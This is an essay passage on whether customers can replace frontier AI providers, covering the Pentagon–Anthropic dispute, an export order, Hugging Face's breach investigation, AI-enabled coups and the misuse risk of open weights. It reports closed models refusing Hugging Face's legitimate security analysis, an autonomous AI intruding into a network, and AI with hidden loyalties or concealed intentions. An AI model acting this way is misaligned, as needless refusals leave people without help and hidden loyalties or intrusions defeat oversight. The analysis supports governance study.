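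Javaid Sofi replied in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that this advice would mainly move power to the cloud companies, including Microsoft. When one of two products that people use together gets cheaper, they have more to spend on the other. Microsoft profited from this in the 1980s by licensing its MS-DOS operating system to every computer maker that wanted it. The makers undercut one another, and Microsoft kept the profitable part of the business. If models become interchangeable, their prices also fall, but customers still need computing power and somewhere to keep the records and tests that Nadella recommends, both of which Microsoft sells. Its Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models, but the tools and billing around them belong to Azure.

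Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, so it would lose something if models became cheap. Sofi answers that Azure, with more than $75 billion in annual revenue, can profit whichever model wins. In any case, Nadella's interest in the advice doesn't make it bad. Sofi recommends following it but considers it incomplete, because a company should also be able to move the whole system around the model to another cloud.

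Sofi is right that a customer can be more dependent on a cloud company with a modest market share than on an AI developer with a large one. Amazon has about 28 per cent of the cloud market, Microsoft 21 and Google 14, while two companies have 86 per cent of business spending on model APIs. But British cloud customers hardly ever change provider, whereas the leading AI model has changed several times since 2023. Europe's new rules on leaving a cloud host deal with only part of the cost.

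### Downloaded weights still need computing power

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist. If each takes up half a byte, which is about as compact as developers usually make them, the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes. A customer therefore needs at least eight high-end AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to run the model at all, and more to serve many people at once. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch found in 2025 that those able to run on a good home computer matched or beat the frontier of a year earlier. A customer with only that kind of hardware is therefore closer to a year behind the frontier than three months.

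Owning chips is expensive unless they are busy. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 per cent of businesses running AI in production said that the chips they used sat idle at least half the time. A company that pays for a chip around the clock but uses it for 12 hours a day pays twice as much for each token as it would if the chip were always busy. A host can share the same chip among many customers, so most companies that choose an open model will rent rather than buy. They can still choose among several hosts, including large ones such as Fireworks, which processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

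Even so, the companies that host open models could not absorb everyone at once. Open models process 19 per cent of American businesses' tokens, so if every customer of a closed model moved to an open one, the volume would rise to more than five times its present level. Microsoft has already told investors that demand for Azure exceeds its capacity. The computers now running closed models could take on much of the work, but only if the companies that control them agreed. Building new capacity takes far longer than redirecting software, and it depends on chips that mostly come from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

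## Three cases from 2026 in which AI access was withdrawn or refused

Three events in 2026 gave more direct evidence than market shares or test scores of how easily customers can replace a frontier provider. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic's models after a dispute over how it could use them. Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models when the US government restricted their export. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to switch models while investigating a break-in because the closed models it tried first refused much of the work.

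### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's conditions of use ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

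In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon's head, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, thought that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. On 24 February 2026 he told Anthropic that his department "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a legal category that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems. He also threatened that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have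 made little sense if Claude had been easy to replace.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian projects, and made the designation formal in early March.

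Some civilian agencies acted within hours, including the office that manages federal staff, which blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But it is easier to stop using a model than to replace it, and on 2 March the health department was still telling its employees to look for alternatives.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. On 5 March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using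 Claude, according to the Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but was late because so many of its systems contained Claude. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence.

Seven months is a long time for the Pentagon to take, with ample money, a direct order from the president and three rivals willing to replace Anthropic. The delay is probably due in part to the security tests and evaluations that every new model must pass before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Litigation doesn't explain the delay well, because the court that temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic in March expressly left the Pentagon free to change supplier.

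The terms the new suppliers accepted are less clear. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Hegseth had required since January that every AI contract permit any lawful use, so the new suppliers presumably agreed to that.

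### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. After the ruling, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

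A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

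The judges disagreed partly about what it means to possess a model. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude already running on Pentagon systems. But at the same hearing Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, pointed out that the department would need a newer model within months, which a secure copy of the old one does not guarantee.

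On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained in April that other agencies could still use Claude, and that defence contractors could still use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

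### Who had power over whom

Anthropic had little power over terms because its rivals were ready to take the work. Supporters of replaceability want this in most markets. The American military did not have to accept one company's judgement about how to fight, and many people who dislike Hegseth's policy would still not want a private firm to make that decision. But the availability of rivals also prevented Anthropic from holding the government to a limit that many people would want. In Emerson's terms, the suppliers could have changed this only by acting together. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers, however, expanded their work with the Pentagon.

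Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had plenty of other customers. Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened that business. More than 100 worried business customers contacted Anthropic, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but its business sales grew quickly.

The government was also less willing to do without Anthropic's most advanced model. In April, about a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model it was offering selected organisations for computer security. According to news reports cited in the US District Court's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began to deploy Mythos. Judge Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The deployment also suggests that Anthropic was harder to replace where its rivals had nothing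 comparable.

### The export order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. A more restricted product, Mythos 5, used the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either one, wherever they were. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, and it replied that other public models could find the same software flaws.

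The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, so American customers lost a service the order would have let them keep.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the fullest account of how the suspension ended. On 26 June the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a notice that day, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after about 19 days, and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds soon afterwards. Some reports round the suspension up to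 three weeks.

The easiest alternative was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that called the suspended models, including any set to adopt the latest model automatically, and to check their commitments to customers and their rules on data before sending the work elsewhere. This was a mild test of switching because the model had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much around it. Losing all of Anthropic's models after a year of use would have done far more damage.

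Fable 5 also returned with new guardrails, which Anthropic added as part of its agreement with the government. They blocked some questions about computer security and passed them to Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that the model also refused basic questions about biology and was more restrictive about programming. By threatening to keep the model off the market, the government had changed the terms of service for customers around the world, most of whom had no say.

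Within two days, the British law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that the US government could cut off every foreign customer from a model at a few hours' notice, even over a purely American dispute. The firm urged companies to plan for this as they would for the failure of any critical supplier. The British government was already trying to reduce what its science secretary, Liz Kendall, called "over-dependencies", and had announced a £500 million fund for domestic AI. But Mishcon judged that no British model came close to Fable 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

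A British bank that lost Fable 5 could have gone to OpenAI or Google, because the order named only Anthropic's models. But the bank would still have depended on the US government. OpenAI had to give US officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. To get outside American control, the bank would probably have needed to run a Chinese open-weight model on hardware outside American reach.

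### Hugging Face's own copy

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. A few days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted an AI model to help work out what had happened.

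Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent this material to closed models through their APIs. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure did not name the closed models, but a later report from Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

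Anthropic had tightened Fable's security guardrails about two weeks earlier to get the export controls lifted. The tighter guardrails may have contributed to the refusals, but they can't fully explain them, because Opus refused too.

Hugging Face had run into a condition of use that it had no time to negotiate, though nobody had cut off its access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, had a similar problem when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work, but a company under attack can't wait for such an adjustment.

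It is unclear whether another closed provider would have helped. Hugging Face referred to "providers" in its first statement but named only Anthropic's models in its later report. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Sacks was arguing against restrictions on open models, so he had a reason to choose a striking example. If he is right, switching between the leading closed providers would not have helped.

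GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in computer security, but it was good enough for reading logs. Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside Hugging Face's network, which no outside API could have done. But Hugging Face is better prepared for this than most companies, because it has its own hardware and its business is built on open models. It advised others to test a locally run model before an emergency, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

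### When another provider is enough

| Case | What stood in the user's way | What the user could turn to | Would another closed provider have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Anthropic's conditions of use | OpenAI, Google and xAI, after about seven months | Yes |
| Fable 5 | A US order aimed at one company's models | Opus 4.8 at once, or another company's model | Yes, unless the order had covered that provider too |
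| Hugging Face | Safeguards on the closed models it tried | GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Only if that provider's safeguards were looser |

In two of the cases, another closed provider met the customer's needs or would have, so neither customer needed published weights. Most commercial disputes also involve a single provider, so competition among a few closed firms gives ordinary customers considerable protection. It protects them much less when the obstacle is a safeguard all the firms have adopted or a government they all have to obey.

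If the US government ordered every American developer and cloud host to stop serving a particular country, customers there could rely only on weights they held on computers outside American reach. A downloaded copy protects an American company less than a foreign one, because a government can forbid people under its own laws to use a model they already have. A government can also interfere with the supply of newer versions. In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on a list that would have required companies to get a licence before dealing with them, according to sources cited by SiliconANGLE. Such a listing could make it harder for companies to get the successor to GLM-5.2, though it would not erase the copies they already have.

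## Which routes to political power replaceability blocks

The Pentagon, Anthropic's customers and Hugging Face each had to find a replacement for a model they wanted to use. A choice of AI providers would not necessarily protect people from someone who used AI to take over their country.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, an AI strategy research organisation. They focused on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and political planning, which they judged to be far beyond the models of April 2025. A coup may be sudden, as when army officers seize the capital, or gradual, as when an elected president strips the courts and parliament of their power to object.

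People seeking political power have always needed supporters. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely join a coup, partly because they expect other soldiers to refuse too. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument that plotters succeed by convincing the army that they have already won. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so a tenth of an army can be enough if the rest do nothing.

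AI could make even those supporters unnecessary. Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent, but called that number "very made up".

### AI that openly obeys one leader

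A president could equip the army with autonomous weapons that follow the president's orders, and replace civil servants with AI systems that do the same. The president could do this openly, because the president is commander-in-chief and could claim that the law required it. Davidson thinks a robot army loyal to one person would clearly violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out.

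Customers' freedom to switch providers does not help when the customer is the government, and it may make matters worse. A supplier that insists on legal checks in its military AI has little influence if the government can buy from a rival, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. Davidson expects a handful of competing companies to have little bargaining power with a president. He also fears that refusing to sell to autocratic governments would only delay them, because China could eventually supply them.

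Published weights weaken the supplier's position further. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails. A government with its own copy could therefore train it to stop refusing orders.

The president's opponents might be unable to stop this even with equally good AI. They could use it to prepare a lawsuit or organise a protest, but Davidson points out that they couldn't install it on government-controlled robots and that it would have no legal authority inside a ministry. Forethought's remedies for this risk therefore divide authority among people more than among suppliers. Military AI should refuse illegal orders, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. For example, orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior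 officials.

### AI with a hidden loyalty

The head of an AI company has no such claim to an army's obedience and would have to act secretly. The company could train its models to appear to serve whoever buys them while working for its chief executive. If AI had already replaced most of the company's researchers, few people would be able to notice. The compromised models could pass this loyalty on to the next generation of models, and eventually to the software for military systems. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal their intentions, though Forethought considered that deception basic and easy to discover.

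Having several suppliers helps most against hidden loyalties in AI models. A second developer with similar abilities can inspect the first one's models, and is more likely to find a hidden loyalty than a government office with weaker tools. Davidson also suggests putting two companies' systems in each military robot. For example, OpenAI's system might control the robot while Anthropic's could shut it down.

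The risk of a coup depends on how an army divides work between its suppliers. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden loyalty, independently of the other. If a coup would need both suppliers' systems, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If each supplier equips half the army and half is enough to seize power, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent, which is almost twice the risk of relying on one supplier. A tenth of an army may be enough, so buying from more companies could increase the risk unless each company's systems can stop the others'.

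The suppliers also have to be independent. Forethought warns that several weapons makers would offer little protection if they all relied on one developer's AI. Companies that build on one open-weight model have the same problem, because a well-hidden loyalty in that model might survive their further training.

Published weights let anyone keep testing a model for hidden loyalties after its release. Davidson describes how a test invented five years later might expose one in a stored copy. Even if the developer locks away its own copies, it can't block access to those that other people have downloaded. However, Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and ideally the code as well, and developers of open-weight models often withhold both.

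Being able to switch providers helps against an AI model's hidden loyalty only after someone discovers it, and by then the customer may have very little time to switch. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Access to the best AI could narrow in two ways. The number of frontier developers might fall because training costs keep rising or a government merges them. Within each company, fewer employees might be allowed to use the most dangerous capabilities, while the chief executive could demand access without restrictions or monitoring. Those who still had access could use it to break into military systems, develop weapons without human staff who might report them, or outmanoeuvre their political opponents.

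Competing developers make it less likely that one group will be far ahead of everyone else, and published weights give everyone at least the capabilities of the published model. But some capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them, so Forethought recommends sharing some capabilities more widely than others.

| Capability | Who should have access | Who should watch over its use |
|---|---|---|
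| Military research and weapons | Few people | Several government bodies |
| Hacking and computer defence | At first, only people securing critical systems | Several independent parties |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors | Reviewers, with more approvals for larger projects |
| Political and general strategy | The public if possible; otherwise company staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Several trusted parties if access is limited |

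A chart in Forethought's report shows how the risks of a coup and of proliferation depend on who has access to a dangerous capability. Proliferation is the spread of the capability to people, such as terrorists, who would misuse it. The risk of a coup is very high if only one actor has access. Giving access to nobody is safe only if the guardrails cannot be bypassed, because anyone who bypassed them would become the sole user. For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought prefers vetted sharing, in which several trusted outsiders get access and monitor one another. It thinks developers can publish most other capabilities with negligible risk.

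OpenAI adopted a form of vetted sharing in September 2026. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This limits proliferation, but it protects less well against a coup if the company alone decides whom to trust, because a company that wanted to abuse its position could leave out the people most likely to object. Forethought's list of trusted outsiders includes independent auditors and legislators from several parties, which would make that harder.

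### Models that outsiders cannot yet use

Companies have their strongest models for months before anyone else can buy them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought's report appeared the following April. Customers can't switch to a model that is not for sale, and nobody outside the company can download it.

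A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 gave an example of what such models can do (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so customers may not get this ability even when the models go on sale.

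For a time, two companies and the US government knew of weaknesses unknown to the public. The companies reported them promptly and say they are not an immediate threat to the public. A less scrupulous developer could have kept such a discovery secret and used it. A right to change provider would not have prevented that, but the existence of a second frontier developer might have, because a company can't count on a secret advantage if a rival may find the same weaknesses.

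Publishing everything would have exposed anyone who had not yet switched to newer cryptographic standards. The two attacks that Anthropic published in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), did not affect any system in use. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. But the weaknesses announced in December are in cryptography that people rely on now. American and British authorities want organisations to switch to newer standards by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

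Unreleased models also widen the gap between open and closed models. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in computer security. That becomes seven to ten months if a company has its closed model for three months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### How much a lag of months matters

The advantage that such a lag gives the leader depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months and a follower reaches each level L months after the leader. In L months the leader's capability doubles L/d times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

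2^(L/d)

If capability doubles every six months, a six-month lag makes the leader twice as capable as the follower. If progress becomes ten times faster, capability doubles every 0.6 months, and the same lag makes the leader 2^10, or 1,024, times as capable.

The larger figure assumes the lag stays at six months, which depends on when the follower also speeds up. Suppose the leader starts with the twofold advantage and then automates its research, which makes its progress ten times faster. Each month the follower continues at the old speed adds one and a half doublings to the leader's advantage.

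| When the follower also becomes ten times faster | Leader's advantage afterwards | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 2 times | 0.6 months |
| One month later | About 6 times | 1.5 months |
| Three months later | About 45 times | 3.3 months |
| Six months later | 1,024 times | 6 months |
| Not within a year | About 524,000 times after a year, and growing | About 11 months after a year, and growing |

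Followers would speed up sooner if they could use strong models for their own AI research, so open weights and competition among sellers could limit the power a leader gains from superior capability, even if the followers never caught up. But the leader has strong reasons to keep its best research models to itself, and the main providers already restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Forethought adds that a leader might use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage their training.

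Whether AI progress will become ten times faster is uncertain. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, or nine times the usual speed. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes possible outcomes ranging from the first successful project becoming, in effect, a world government to competitors soon catching up because bottlenecks slow everyone down.

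The formula also treats capability as a single quantity that doubles at regular intervals, and it does not measure political power. A twofold lead might be decisive if it let the leader break into a military network that the follower could not, while a 1,024-fold lead might achieve much less if the army kept its weapons off networks and its soldiers still refused illegal orders.

### One Western project or several

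Some proposals would merge the leading Western companies into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain.

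One argument for a merger is that Western companies would no longer race each other. Pooling their computing power might also increase the US lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down when the risks were greatest. But China might respond by speeding up its own work, and a single large project might be slow and bureaucratic. A merger could also make models harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, although the project would be a more tempting target.

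A single AI project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the US government than rival companies would, so the project and the government would be less likely to restrain each other. People outside the project would probably get weaker AI at higher prices, because it wouldn't have to offer good products to keep its customers.

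A single AI project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, but customers would still depend on one developer, as they do when several clouds host the same closed model. Forethought points out that the project could reverse this policy more easily than separate companies could stop competing. Still, Davidson said in the AXRP interview that a very carefully designed single project might carry less risk of a coup than today's lightly regulated companies. He thought several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

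Several companies are also less independent than they look if they are all in one country. Davidson could think of no weapons manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own products, and suggested that one reason was that several suppliers would have had to conspire. Two or three AI companies could agree more easily than a whole arms industry, and a government might not need their agreement if it could take control of them all. Forethought therefore suggests dividing decisions among countries as well, either by treaty or by supporting frontier development and chip production in more than one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), presented as work in progress, examines a joint project between governments. Chinese developers already provide an alternative outside the US government's control, though they have to answer to the Chinese government.

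### Equal weights, unequal computing power

Even if everyone had the same model, those with more computing power could do far more with it. A civic group with 80 chips could run ten copies of a model that needs eight chips, while a company with 800,000 could run 100,000 copies. The company could search for weaknesses in thousands of computer systems at once, or let the model work much longer on each problem, which often improves the results. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. It accepts that sharing a model may still leave a few people with exclusive capabilities if they hold most of the computing power.

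A company can also gain a great deal of power by selling its AI widely. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the example of a developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all the economic benefit. Replaceability should work better against this than against a secret military advantage, because such a company depends on customers who could switch to another provider.

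### What a weaker model can still do

Citizens may not need the best model to notice abuses of power. GLM-5.2, for example, was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation. Journalists could similarly use an open model to search thousands of government contracts for signs that a ministry was buying AI loyal to one person. Opposition parties could use one to find legal weaknesses that a president might exploit.

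This kind of help is most valuable against a gradual coup, which may take years and leaves a trail of laws, appointments and purchases. The government's critics could also keep running an open model on their own hardware if companies had to stop serving them. But they can't use an open model to uncover a plan that exists only inside a company's data centre, and it would be little use against autonomous weapons already in the streets. The government can also run the same model on far more chips to watch its critics. Evidence of abuse helps only while courts, legislators or soldiers are still able and willing to act on it.

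## What publishing model weights adds to the risk of misuse

An open model that helps a journalist search government contracts is just as available to a criminal. The risk a release adds depends on what the developer could have prevented by keeping the weights private, and on what the criminal could already do without them.

### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, ban the people responsible, and filter requests and answers. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the company can fix the flaw for every user at once or, if that fails, withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out.

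In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and people were soon downloading the model more than three million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected copy but couldn't make anyone install it.

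Users can also remove the safeguards themselves. If a filter runs alongside the model, they can switch it off. Refusals are harder to remove because training builds them into the weights, but the dangerous knowledge is still there, and further training can undo the refusals. Most people would not know how to do this, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone else. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. Companies sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on ordinary data.

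Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, is one of the two organisations behind their framework, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The hardware is a real obstacle, since Kimi K3 needs at least eight high-end chips, but attackers can rent chips, and smaller models keep improving.

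Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models less safe. Attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Finding these weaknesses using only a closed model is harder because its provider can monitor the attempts.

### What to compare a release with

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as the risk that an open release adds compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Showing that people can misuse an open model is therefore not enough to show that publishing it added risk. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on which alternatives they include.

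Suppose someone who wants to cause a particular kind of harm would have a 4 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with the full help of a new model. The table shows how much publishing that model adds to the risk. The last two rows assume that an equally capable closed model is already on sale and that anyone blocked by its safeguards uses an older open model instead.

| What the attacker can already use | Chance of success per 10,000 | Added by the release |
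|---|---|---|
| The internet only | 1 | 3 |
| An older open model | 2 | 2 |
| The older open model, and a closed one whose safeguards stop 9 attackers in 10 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| The older open model, and a closed one whose safeguards stop half | 3 | 1 |

If closed models have weak safeguards, releasing an open model of the same ability adds little risk. If those safeguards improve, the marginal risk of an open release rises, even though the open model hasn't changed. The table also leaves out one advantage of closed models: the provider may notice attackers who get past the safeguards.

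The usual objection to this approach is that many small increases add up. If each of 20 successive releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over what was already available, each looks acceptable on its own, but together they raise the risk to about 2.7 times its starting level. The 2025 report therefore advises setting a limit on total risk first and judging each release against that limit.

The added risk also depends on timing. If another developer would publish an equally capable model three months later anyway, a release adds only three months of risk. But several developers could each use this argument to excuse their own release, even though together they would have made the capability available to everyone.

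### How much models help with biology

Biological weapons are the most feared misuse because a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people. The evidence that models help people develop them comes mostly from written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities (recounted in Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

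Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could make use of this ability. They gave 57 people with little biological training problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The participants did some of the work with several leading models and some with only the internet. They were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

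A model's ability to answer questions about viruses doesn't show that it can help someone grow one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of such help in a real laboratory, run in summer 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading closed models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

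Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, though chance could explain a difference of that size. At 21 of the 22 stages of the work that the researchers tracked, more people with models reached the stage than people without. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

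So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers also simplified some of the work and provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. Someone who helped to run the trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

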